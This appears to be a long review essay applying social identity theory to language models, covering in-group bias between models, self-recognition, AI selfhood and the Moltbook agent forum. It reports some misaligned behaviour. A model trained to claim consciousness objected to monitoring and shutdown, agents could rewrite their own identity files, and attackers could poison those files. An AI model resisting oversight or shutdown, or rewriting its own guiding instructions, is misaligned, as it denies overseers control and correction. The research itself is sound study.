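### A preference for machine-written text

Models can also disadvantage people when no label identifies who is human. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models wrote descriptions of the same items, then chose between a human version and a machine version without being told who had written either. Each pair appeared in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

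For comparison, 13 research assistants made the same kind of choice. These are the percentages of choices that went to descriptions written by GPT-4:

| | Human judges | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

Laurito and colleagues count only the difference between the columns as bias, since good writing should appeal to people too. That difference depends on only about six human judges for each kind of item. It also varied with the model that wrote the text. When GPT-3.5 wrote the film summaries, people chose them 57 per cent of the time and models 56 per cent.

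In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that without a label the models may have reacted to familiar features of style, which would be "style-based overfitting" and not bias towards a group. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accepted that one could describe the result this way. They replied that the models would still be treating a style of prose as evidence that a product is better, and that people who write their own adverts would still lose out.

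Both sides can be right, because one describes a cause and the other a consequence. The cause matters for social identity theory. For example, a reader who enjoys short sentences may buy more books by journalists without thinking of journalists as "us", or even knowing which authors are journalists.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to ask whether each model particularly liked its own writing. With five writers and five judges, there are 25 combinations for each kind of item, and in five of them a model judges its own text. Some models write more appealing text than others, and some judges choose machine text more often than others. Żatuchin therefore modelled the share of choices that went to the machine text as

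share = overall average + writer effect + judge effect + own-model premium + noise

where the premium applies only when writer and judge are the same model. Because each model appears once as its own judge, the estimated premium is simply the average of the five self-judged combinations minus the average of the other 20. For products, this was 78.8 per cent minus 77.5 per cent. Over all three kinds of item, the premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. A real premium of five points would have shown up 97 per cent of the time, so a large one is unlikely, but the data cannot exclude one of two or three.

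GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only pair from the same developer, favored each other's text slightly less than the statistical model predicted. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest, but the analysis uses public data that others can check.

Llama and GPT-4 therefore both seem to prefer GPT-4's prose, possibly because both can predict it easily. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to text they found easier to predict, whoever had written it. Models trained on similar text would tend to find the same writing predictable, so they would favour one another's work without classifying it as AI-written.

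Other studies have found some favouritism within model families. Żatuchin reports estimates of about 3 to 12 points from studies that excluded models' judgements of their own text. The same review describes a test by Chae and colleagues in which the label "self" alone changed a judge's scores. Style and labels can evidently both influence a judgement, so an experiment must vary them separately to show which is responsible.

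### When the label and the style disagree

The peers in Soffer and colleagues' study gave only a letter, so they could be recognized by their labels but not by their writing style. Laurito and colleagues used unlabeled texts, which left style as the cue. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* used false family labels, so that label and style conflicted.

In one of its games, between 9 and 25 agents from up to five model families had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In another, they repeatedly voted to remove a member of the group. All the agents won or lost together, and the rules did not reward loyalty to a family. Each round, an agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two others. The researchers measured how often the recipients adopted that vote in the next round, and whether the resulting clusters of agreement matched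 the families.

The clusters matched the visible labels in all 24 experiments with labels, both true and false, and matched the families in none of the 12 without them. On a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means a perfect match, these were the averages for nine agents divided equally among three families:

| | Leader election | Removal game |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, compared with true families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
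| True labels | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| False labels, compared with labels shown | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| False labels, compared with true families | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Factions also formed when the labels were colours instead of family names. The researchers measured style by how predictable each model found the others' messages. Messages from its own family were slightly more predictable, but this was also true in the unlabelled groups, where no factions formed. When the labels were false, similarity in style still followed the true families, but the factions followed the labels. In these games, then, factions formed mainly because of the labels. True labels did produce clearer factions than false ones in the leader election, so a shared style or shared weights may also have contributed.

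The factions hurt the groups' performance. With true labels, the groups' success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent, and they took 30 per cent more rounds on average to decide. The researchers also had agents elect a leader whose answer to a difficult science question became the group's answer. Labelled groups were right about a tenth less often than unlabelled ones.

The agents organised their votes around the labels, but these results don't show that they cared about the groups. When nine agents are otherwise alike, a voter needs some reason to pick one, and a matching label provides it. If each family then settles on its own candidate, no candidate reaches three quarters of the votes. This may be only the preference for a match that Deschrijver and Ramsey found in people, although here it can block a collective decision.

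### Where one model ends and the next begins

The families in these games are less distinct than their names suggest. Developers train models on overlapping collections of web text, which now include much writing by earlier models. They also use distillation, training one model on another's outputs. A small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's answers could count as a Qwen because of its original weights or as a DeepSeek because of what it learned. Żatuchin cites research on "preference leakage", in which models acting as judges favoured models related to them by inheritance as well as members of their own family.

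Training can also lead a model to misidentify itself. Much of the web text in which a chatbot introduces itself comes from ChatGPT, so another company's model may repeat the introduction and name OpenAI as its maker. Most of a model's training text was written before the model existed, so the text may contain nothing about that model. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) quotes GPT-5's reasoning about who had written a text: "gpt-5 isn't released yet, so that's not real."

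That remark came from a test of self-recognition in ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, and then all ten tried to identify the writer of each text from a list of the ten models. They were right between 10 and 11 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. Only four or five of them ever named themselves as the writer. For the longer texts, 97.7 per cent of the guesses went to GPT or Claude models, although those models had written only 40 per cent of the texts.

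When asked whether they had written a text, the models were less accurate than if they had always answered "no". That answer would have been right 90 per cent of the time, but the models averaged 82 per cent on the short texts and 72 per cent on the longer ones. Unfamiliarity with model names does not seem to be the main problem, because most of the models could say which family a well-known name belonged to. Their written reasoning suggests they were biased towards associating good writing with GPT and Claude. Bai and colleagues suggest that training data or distillation may be responsible, but they could not test either.

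This bias makes reputation an unlikely explanation for Soffer and colleagues' result for model families, although the two teams tested different models. If Soffer and colleagues' models favoured GPT as strongly, they should have conformed more often to seven GPT models than to unlabelled peers, but they conformed about half as often.

Earlier evidence on self-recognition is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could to some extent tell their own writing from that of other models and people, and that this ability was associated with a preference for their own answers. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability, because models picked the answer they judged best. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes a study by Ackerman and colleagues in which a chat-trained Llama model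 succeeded at several recognition tasks but its base model did poorly. Some models can therefore recognise their own text under some conditions, perhaps because chat training gives them a consistent style.

### Recognising a place in the conversation

Some of the disagreement may come from what counts as a model's own text. In a chat, software labels every message as coming from the assistant, the user or the system (usually the developer). Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put identical messages under each label and looked for differences inside 25 open-weight models.

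In 13 of the models, the internal representation of a message clearly differed when the message appeared as the assistant's. Seven of the 13 could also identify the message as their own, and no model without the internal difference could. When asked who had written a message, one of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for other messages.

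Li and colleagues then altered the difference directly in six of the models. When they replaced a small part of the representation of an assistant message with the corresponding part for a user message, the models largely stopped identifying the message as their own. The reverse change made them identify user messages as their own more often, though in some models only slightly. This is strong evidence that the models use this difference to judge whether a message is theirs.

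But the mark only identifies a position in the conversation. The model didn't have to have written the assistant message, so a model that passes this test could also claim a sentence that a person had typed into the assistant's position. It can keep track of its side of a conversation without being able to pick out its own prose from ten samples. The mark is also of little help in identifying group members, because another Qwen model's message would normally arrive from outside and look like anyone else's.

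### A group that cannot recognise its members

A group can form even when its members are poor at recognizing one another. Tajfel's schoolboys formed groups based on labels alone, though they could not have identified an "overestimator" by looking at him and many of them had the wrong label. The factions in the voting games also formed around labels, including among agents whose labels were false.

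Labels matter more to these models than to most human groups, however. Welsh people can usually find one another by accent, family or school, and can challenge an outsider who claims to be Welsh. A group of Qwen models has few such ways to identify its members. The models showed no tendency to cluster by model family without labels, and they mostly followed the labels even when these were wrong. A shared family name can therefore organise their behaviour, but whoever writes the labels decides which models count as members.

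A model may find it easier to apply the broader category of AI to itself, since it doesn't have to know which company made it. But the broader category doesn't make it any easier to check whether others belong. The "AI assistants" in Soffer and colleagues' experiment were lines of text from a script, and the models still followed answers labelled as theirs more often than the same answers without a label.

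## Copy, character or collective: what a model takes itself to be

Social identity theory begins with separate people and explains when they come to think of themselves as a group. With language models, it is unclear how many individuals there are. Two instances with the same weights could be two members of a group or one individual in two places. Whether a model shows group bias when it helps its copy depends on which description is right, or at least on which one the model acts on.

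Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, lists six ways of drawing the boundary of an AI self, which Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues distinguished in *The Artificial Self* (2026):

- weights: the trained numbers, wherever they run
- instance: one running conversation or task
- collective: all the running instances together
- lineage: the succession of versions, such as one Claude model after another
- character: a recognisable way of thinking and responding
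- situated system: the model together with its prompt, notes and tools

Douglas and colleagues also studied whether models can adopt these boundaries and whether doing so affects their behaviour. Loi points out that a boundary would not be the true one just because a model adopted it. But group behaviour depends more on what members believe than on whether they are right, since Tajfel and Turner require only that people define themselves as members.

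### How a conversation can change a model's self-description

A model's description of itself can change during a conversation even if nobody tells it to play a part. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses a conversation in which Lu and colleagues gradually got the model Qwen 3 32B to focus on its own experience, until it claimed to be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this character Aura. People often write to him believing they have brought out a conscious being in a chatbot.

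Lu and colleagues tracked the change in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They had already recorded the activations of three models answering questions in 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. The roles differed most along a dimension they named the assistant axis, with teachers and librarians at the assistant end and demons and sages at the other. As the conversation went on, Qwen moved steadily away from the assistant end. When the researchers limited this movement, Qwen stopped talking like Aura.

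Beckmann and Butlin then changed the model's self-description without changing the text of the conversation. A model stores intermediate results for each token it processes and uses them to produce later ones. They shifted the stored results for the model's own replies by about 15 per cent along the assistant axis, then asked each version "who are you?" ten times. The unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a language model. On 12 other questions, the average score for Aura-like answers fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

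This was a small test on one model, but it suggests that a persona can sustain itself because the model bases new replies on its earlier ones. Chen's agents likewise continued whatever pattern of giving appeared under their own names.

Changing how a model describes itself can also change its other attitudes. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Chua and colleagues trained a model on 600 short exchanges where it claimed to be conscious. Afterwards, it objected to monitoring and shutdown and expressed a desire for autonomy. It may have learned from its original training text that machines which claim to be conscious usually express such attitudes.

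### What could persist from one reply to the next

A model's view of itself might be wrong, so philosophers have also asked what, if anything, lasts through a conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers rejects the most obvious candidate, the model, meaning the function that the weights define. According to Beckmann and Butlin, his reasons are that a model in this sense is an abstraction, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may compute one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can serve many conversations at once.

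On the virtual-instance view, the individual is the model as it runs through one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Jonathan Birch regards this lasting conversational partner as an illusion, because the steps of a conversation are too loosely connected for anything to persist through them. A model produces each token in a separate pass through its weights, and Birch argues that successive passes share only those weights and the transcript. A person, by contrast, carries memories, intentions and a character from one moment to the next.

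Beckmann and Butlin reply that each pass also draws on the stored results of earlier passes. In Llama 3 70B, the pass at token 101 has 8 separate connections in each of 80 layers to each of the 100 earlier tokens, or 64,000 in total. Some of the information these connections carry resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the first word of its own line.

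This is a good reply to Birch's claim that the passes share only a transcript and weights. However, a weather simulation also carries many results from one step to the next, so the number of connections alone cannot establish a lasting individual. The case for one depends on whether states like the "rabbit" plan count as intentions.

Some services switch models in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers thinks the same individual can survive the switch, because he identifies the individual with the thread, a series of virtual instances that each continue the conversation from the last. Beckmann and Butlin object that the new model cannot use the old one's stored results and has to process the transcript again. If the old model planned to end a line with "rabbit" and the switch came after "His hunger", the new model would receive those two words but not the plan, and might end the line with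 "habit" instead.

Conversations that begin with a helpful assistant and end with a different persona, Aura, are a problem for the virtual-instance view. Beckmann and Butlin consider an instance-persona view, on which the change of persona creates a new mind. But Aura can still draw on everything the model stored as an assistant, so the new mind would be connected to another mind's thoughts from the start. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became rude and impulsive after an iron rod passed through his brain, but he kept his memories, and people generally regard him as the same man with a changed personality.

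Beckmann and Butlin's other proposal is the model-persona view, on which a single mind is present wherever the same model shows the same persona. On this view, a user who loses a long conversation with Aura and then gets the model to produce Aura again has found the same individual. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with the television series *Pantheon*, in which several copies of an uploaded engineer work at the same time, each unaware of the others. The main objection is that no memories or intentions pass between the copies. Two of them might also learn contradictory things from different users, so that a single mind would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin answer that different experiences can also lead a person to believe different things at different times.

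This view holds only if personas have fairly clear boundaries, and the evidence for that is partial. Models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on extreme sports shifted in very similar internal directions, towards a persona that researchers describe as evil. That suggests models tend to settle into a few stable characters, but most of the 275 roles could still lack clear boundaries.

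Loi argues that character alone cannot identify an individual. A person who writes a good parody of Claude reproduces its character without being Claude, and a conversation can lose that character while the same instance continues. Loi compares the character to David Gilmour's guitar style, which listeners can recognise in another player's solo. Users may likewise recognise Claude's character without knowing which individual, if any, they have met. But they may be recognising only stock phrases such as "load-bearing", and Loi proposes experiments to test this.

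These accounts differ on how many individuals a set of copies contains. If a company runs 1,000 conversations on one model, all with the default persona, there are 1,000 individuals on the virtual-instance view. On the model-persona view there is only one, so the copies are not a group.

### Three copies and one budget

Suppose that A, B and C are instances of the same model, each with a job to finish, and that D is an agent running on another company's model. Each job could use 6 hours of computing time, but only 12 hours are left, and A decides who gets them. Assume that A puts its own interests first and that an hour is worth the same on every job. A could then divide the hours as follows:

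| What A takes B and C to be | A | B | C | D | Why B and C get their share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Self-interest |
| Fellow members | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | In-group favouritism |
| Strangers | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Neither |

If A identifies with the weights or the collective, all three jobs are its own, so splitting the hours 6, 6 and 0 would suit it as well as 4 each. If A identifies with its instance and regards the copies as fellow group members, it finishes its own job and then favours the copies over D. If it regards them as strangers, it has no reason to prefer them to D.

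An experimenter who compared only B's hours with D's would find a gap of 4 in the first case and 3 in the second, and might call both in-group favouritism. To tell the cases apart, the experimenter could make an hour worth twice as much on B's job. If A regards B as itself, it should give B's job all 6 hours before its own, because it would lose nothing by doing so. A loyal colleague would have to weigh B's gain against its own loss.

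The test is imperfect because loyal people also make sacrifices. In self-categorization theory, someone who thinks in terms of "we" treats the group's interests as her own, so self-interest and loyalty can be hard to separate in people too.

The other boundaries would change whom A counts as itself. If A identified with its character, it would no longer count C once a prompt had given C the character of a Roman senator, and it would count D if D had the same character as A. If A identified with its lineage, it might save some hours for its successor. If A counted its notes and tools as part of itself, B would be someone else, because B has different notes.

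The example assumes that A has interests, but these may depend on its persona. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who found an internal signal of how much a model favours a task. In the default assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but with the evil persona it was strong for phishing. Two copies with different personas might therefore disagree about which job deserved the hours.

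### Cooperation without group feeling

Copies may have a reason to cooperate even if each cares only about its own points. Suppose that two copies play a prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating. These are their payoffs, with the copy's points first:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Copy cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Copy defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A copy that is certain its twin will choose as it does can expect 3 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it has a reason to cooperate. It does not need to be certain. If *p* is the probability that the twin makes the same choice, whichever that is, the copy expects

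- 3*p* points from cooperating
- *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p* points from defecting

Cooperating is better when 3*p* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, which means when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

The standard objection is that the copy's choice is good evidence of the twin's but does not cause it. If the twin cooperates, the copy earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the twin defects, the copy earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Causal decision theory, which ranks choices by their effects, therefore recommends defecting even against a perfect copy. Evidential decision theory, which ranks choices by the payoff one can expect given that one makes them, recommends cooperating.

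Evidential theorists point out that two copies that cooperate, as their theory advises, earn 3 points each, while two that defect, as causal theory advises, earn 1 each. Causal theorists reply that each cooperating copy was lucky to face another cooperator and would have earned 5 by defecting. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, so neither choice shows that a model reasons badly.

Sharing weights doesn't guarantee a high *p*, either, because models usually pick each token with some randomness. If a copy knew that its model cooperates 60 per cent of the time, and the two copies made their random choices independently, it could learn nothing more about its twin's choice from its own. Its own choice is informative when it doesn't know what its model tends to do. The two choices are also less closely linked if the twin has a different prompt or history.

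Revealing the twin's move would help distinguish this reasoning from group loyalty. Once the copy knows that the twin has cooperated, its own choice is no longer evidence about what the twin will do, and defecting earns 2 more points. A copy that cooperates anyway must have another reason, such as loyalty, fairness or a habit from training.

### Games against oneself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models cooperate differently when they believe they are playing themselves. In each of the 20 rounds of a public goods game, both players received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player got back only 0.8 of each point it contributed. But if both contributed everything, each ended the round with 16 points instead of 10.

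A player that expects a copy to match its choices therefore has a reason to contribute. It loses 0.2 on each extra point it contributes and gains 0.8 from each extra point the other player contributes. It can therefore expect to gain overall if it thinks the other player will match more than a quarter of any increase.

Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent as "another AI agent". In the other, it gave the model's own name, which was false. Some prompts also instructed the model to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff. In a second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models who their opponent was and no longer asked for reasoning before each move. The table shows how many more points per round the models contributed when the prompt gave their own name:

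| | Both collective, first study | Both collective, second study | Both selfish, first study | Both selfish, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | 2.98 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | 3.25 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 | −1.10 | 0.35 | 1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | 2.64 | −0.63 |

The selfish players in the first study behaved as one would expect if they were reasoning about a twin. The collective players gave less to themselves than to a stranger, which neither that reasoning nor group loyalty explains. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of defection.

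In the second study, the effect on selfish players almost disappeared or reversed. Long and Teplica consider the two studies broadly consistent because many of the differences remained statistically significant. But a model with a settled attitude to its copies would probably keep that attitude when the wording changed.

In a third study, four real copies of a model played together, all with the same instructions. Collective Sonnet 4 players contributed up to about 2.5 points more when the prompt gave their own name, the opposite of the first study's result. Selfish Qwen3 players also gave more, whereas selfish Llama 4 players gave less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

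The models may not have understood the name as referring to themselves. Sonnet 4 once seems to have taken its own name for another system's, reasoning that the mention of "Claude Sonnet 4" suggested "I'm playing against another AI". Other reasoning described both players as AIs with similar abilities, which could mean that the model saw its opponent as a fellow group member or that it expected the opponent to make the same choice. Long and Teplica also had no condition in which the prompt named a different model, so some of the effect might come from giving the opponent any name at all.

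### Members who really are interchangeable

Copies that have just started with the same prompt have no individual differences for depersonalisation to push into the background. The meta-contrast ratio divides by the average difference among members, which is zero in this case, so the ratio has no finite value. Any difference from an outsider, however small, should therefore make the copies stand out as a group as sharply as possible.

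Yet agents from the same model family did not form factions in the voting games when nobody labelled them. The theory can partly account for this, because it concerns the differences that members perceive. An instance sees only another agent's messages, which don't show that the two have identical weights.

Depersonalisation could mean more once the copies have had different experiences. Suppose ten copies are moving a company's files and one discovers that their method is damaging the files. It could stop, acting on information that only it has. But if it carries on because "we" use this method, it puts what the copies share above what it knows as an individual. An experimenter could measure how often this happens, with and without a reminder that the others are copies.

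The reminder would also help distinguish depersonalisation from sensible deference. Nine independent experts who disagree with someone are probably right, but nine copies of one model are weaker evidence because they may all make the same mistake. An instance that understood this should trust its own discovery more after the reminder, whereas one that came to think as "we" should trust it less.

Lu and colleagues' study of roles found a distinction inside some models that might be relevant. The second most important dimension for Qwen and Llama ran from "swarm" and "hive" to "teenager" and "amateur", although Gemma showed no such dimension. The dimension concerns characters the models were playing. The finding would be more interesting if steering an instance towards the "hive" end made it ignore information that the other copies lacked.

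### A need to be different

In her 1991 optimal distinctiveness theory, Marilynn Brewer proposed that people need both to belong and to be different, and that they identify most strongly with groups that satisfy both needs. Being interchangeable with others is a problem in this theory because it leaves the need to be different unmet. Someone who feels lost in a large crowd looks for a smaller group, and someone who feels isolated looks for a larger one. The need to be different does not require the group to be better than others, unlike positive distinctiveness in Tajfel and Turner's theory, though Brewer expected people to prefer a good group if all else was equal.

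Belonging to a group of copies can still satisfy the wish to be different if the group stands out from other models and from people. But when nearly everyone present is a copy, being "one of the Claudes" distinguishes nobody, and Brewer's theory would predict that instances start to identify with something narrower, such as their job or project.

Self-categorization theory makes a similar prediction without assuming a need to be different, because a category that covers everyone fits the situation badly. But fit only selects among existing differences. A need to be different should also lead copies to create new ones, for example by inventing names or mannerisms.

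There is little reason to assume that models need to stand out. Brewer traced this need to human evolution, in which people depended on groups to survive. Training rewards a model for predicting text and giving useful answers. People who want to stand out wrote much of that text, so a model may still write as they do.

Distinct roles among copies of a model would be poor evidence that the copies need to be different from one another. People sometimes satisfy both of the needs in Brewer's theory, to belong and to be different, by taking a unique role in a shared project. But developers also make one instance a planner and another a tester to divide the work. An experiment would need a task in which being different brings no advantage, and would have to account for the variety that random sampling produces. If the copies set themselves apart more after learning that the others were identical,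 Brewer's theory would have some support.

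## Agents given lasting memory: Moltbook and stored identity files

Two new copies of a model with the same prompt have no past and nothing to distinguish them. Notes stored from earlier sessions can give each copy its own past and let it keep a name, a character and a record of its dealings with others. This brings it closer to the people social identity theory describes. In early 2026, people connected many thousands of agents to a forum called Moltbook, where some agents wrote about "we agents" and complained about humans.

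### An identity in text files

The software behind Moltbook's agents was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs continuously on a user's computer and lets a language model carry out tasks. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists the text files in which OpenClaw keeps an agent's identity:

- SOUL.md: its persona, tone and limits
- IDENTITY.md: its name, a description of itself and an emoji, written when the user first sets it up
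- MEMORY.md: lasting facts, preferences and important decisions
- AGENTS.md: its working instructions, including how to use its memory

OpenClaw adds these files to the model's context on every turn. By default it shortens any file longer than 20,000 characters, so the model doesn't see the part that was cut. The agent may retrieve some of that text later, because OpenClaw also keeps passages in a database that the agent can search by meaning, according to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

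The files survive a change of model because they are plain text. But the new model has its own default persona, so the same description, such as "a blunt, curious assistant", may produce a different character. The new model also lacks any plans the old one formed but did not write down.

*ASTELD* (2026) warns that an attacker who alters an agent's identity files, for example through a malicious add-on, changes its behaviour in every later session. Agents with permission to edit their own SOUL.md can also change their own behaviour this way, and *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) mentions cases in which an agent's personality drifted or became hostile.

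### The Ada study

In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) studied how a stored identity affects a single agent, Ada, a research assistant that Tanner runs on Claude Sonnet. The agent's 4,200-token identity file, called the Card, contains a fixed sentence about who Ada is, eleven values, a description of Ada's voice and six answers copied from real sessions. Software adds the Card to every session, along with relevant notes from earlier ones.

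Tanner asked seven questions with and without the Card. One challenged Ada to prove that it had a persistent identity, and another asked for an update on its research. On a five-point scale, the answers averaged 4.67 with the Card and 2.50 without it.

Tanner also compared the first ten tokens of the answers, using the distance

*d* = √JSD

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the amount of information that an answer's opening gives about whether the Card was present. The distance is 0 if the openings are equally common in both conditions, and about 0.83 if the two conditions share no openings. It was 0.83 for the research update but only 0.28 for the challenge to Ada's identity. Tanner suggests that Claude's training had already given it a firm way of answering the challenge, which the Card only partly overcame. GPT-4o's political leaning resisted a Republican label in a similar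 way.

In 200 research updates, Ada produced 55 different openings, while the model without the Card always used the same one. Tanner treats this variety as a sign of identity. But in another sample, 94 per cent of Ada's updates began with the same word, the start of a stage direction in which Ada sets something down. And the model without the Card had no research to report, so its uniform answer is unsurprising.

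Ada's identity showed no measurable fading in contexts of up to 150,000 tokens when Tanner filled them with varied text. It had seemed to fade in an earlier test, where he lengthened the context by repeating one block of text. In a preliminary test, however, ten turns of sycophantic pressure suppressed Ada's usual way of answering, and adding the Card again did not restore it.

This is weak evidence about identity in general. Tanner studied one agent on one model, scored the answers himself and describes Ada as a contributor to the research. He also varied only the Card, not the notes from earlier sessions, so the results show what a stored self-description can do but not what a remembered past adds to it. None of the seven questions was about groups.

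### How agents came to post on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum for AI agents, modelled on Reddit and divided into topic communities called submolts. Humans were only supposed to read it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent took part. Its owner installed a set of instructions from Moltbook and confirmed ownership by email and a post on X. Every 30 minutes, the agent then fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server and worked through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The instructions included the advice to "be the friend who shows up".

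Agents soon posted about being conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism based on moulting crustaceans, and wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Many called their owners "my human". Screenshots spread quickly, and some commentators took them as signs that the agents were forming a society.

It is unclear how many agents were on Moltbook and who was writing the posts. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security firm Wiz traced the site's claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts. The news site 404 Media found that a flaw let people post directly as any agent.

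### How much came from people

Ning Li tried to separate human influence from the agents' own activity by looking at when they posted. An agent that posts on a schedule should leave fairly even gaps between posts, whereas a person who prompts it at irregular times makes the gaps uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give a coefficient of 0. Gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours have the same mean but give a coefficient above 1.

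The data covered 226,938 posts over 14 days, and 9,838 accounts had posted often enough to classify. Li counted 15.3 per cent of these accounts as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8 per cent as influenced by humans (above 1), with the rest in between.

These figures are rough estimates because an agent can post irregularly without a person's help. The checklist let agents decide whether to post, so one that checked the site every 30 minutes but posted only on some visits would also leave uneven gaps. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours, and Li infers that accounts under human control returned first. But the paper also reports that autonomous accounts rose to 47.9 per cent in the days after the restart, and gives the conflicting explanation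 that they resumed before the human operators did.

Li looked for the first post on each of six themes that had spread widely outside the site, and none came from a clearly autonomous account. The accounts that started the posts about consciousness and Crustafarianism posted at irregular intervals. The phrase "my human" appeared in Moltbook's instructions, which included a suggestion that agents share something they had helped their human with. Anti-human manifestos made up only 0.43 per cent of posts before the shutdown and 0.06 per cent after it. In 118 identical posts, the line "AI Agents United - No more humans" appeared with a request for votes, and all of them came from accounts with very irregular timing.

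Even if a human started a theme, that does not explain why other agents took it up. People also join movements that somebody else started, so the next question is whether the agents influenced one another.

### Interaction without much influence

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, analysed 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February. They represented each post's meaning as a list of numbers to measure how similar posts were. Agents with at least ten posts changed only modestly between the first and second half of their posts. These agents did not change in a common direction or move towards the site's average.

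The agents showed no sign of adapting to feedback. An agent's next posts were no closer to its most popular earlier ones than chance would predict. An agent that commented on another's post also did not go on to write posts more like it. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and only one received recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts.

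In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied about a month of activity by 148,000 agents and reached a different conclusion. They report that agents posted more after their most upvoted post, especially agents that were already popular, and that these later posts matched the agents' stated personas less closely. An agent can drift away from its persona without moving towards what was popular, so the change in content is compatible with Li, Li and Zhou's result. But the votes may not have caused either change. Feng and colleagues measured posting by the share of an agent's posts that came after its most popular one, and this share exceeds half whenever the popular post came early, even if votes had no effect. Agents' posts also matched their personas less and less over their first week in general.

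### Norms without stable groups

Feng and colleagues also looked for norms in the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts. A language model found a clear recurring pattern in 130 of them. Agents objected when automated posts about a token called mbc-20 flooded the site. Of 886 posts discussing the flood in submolts devoted to other subjects, 305 complained about it. Some of these complaints appeared in submolts that the flood had not reached.

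This looks like members defending a group's norms, but shared instructions can also produce recurring patterns, and an agent whose feed is full of spam has an obvious reason to mention it. *Got a Secret?* (2026) points out that agents can follow a community's norms without internalising them, because other agents' messages in the context are enough. Stronger evidence of internalisation would be an agent that followed its submolt's norms elsewhere, with no posts from that submolt in its context.

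The submolts were also poor candidates for stable groups. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found that 92.5 per cent of submolts covered every topic in roughly equal proportions. Nearly 98 per cent of agents never posted in a submolt that matched their profile, and 91.4 per cent of agents that started a thread never returned to it. Only 3.3 per cent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms.

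Changes to Moltbook's instructions affected agents' behaviour more clearly than other agents did. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes in 41 archived copies of the instruction files. New posting limits altered behaviour immediately, but agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that about 185,000 active agents showed many of the statistical regularities of human communities, in how activity and popularity were distributed and how discussions branched. But these regularities describe the group's overall activity, which can resemble a human community's even if no member identifies with the group.

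### Who said "we agents"

Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, measured claims of a shared AI identity more directly. They compared 1,062 posts about outside events, such as court rulings, security breaches and new benchmark results, with 300 other posts, all from 19 April to 3 May. They used a language model to identify posts with strong identity claims. A post qualified if its author identified as one of the AI agents and did at least two of the following: claimed that agents share a situation, contrasted agents with others such as humans or AI companies, or stated what agents are owed or threatened by.

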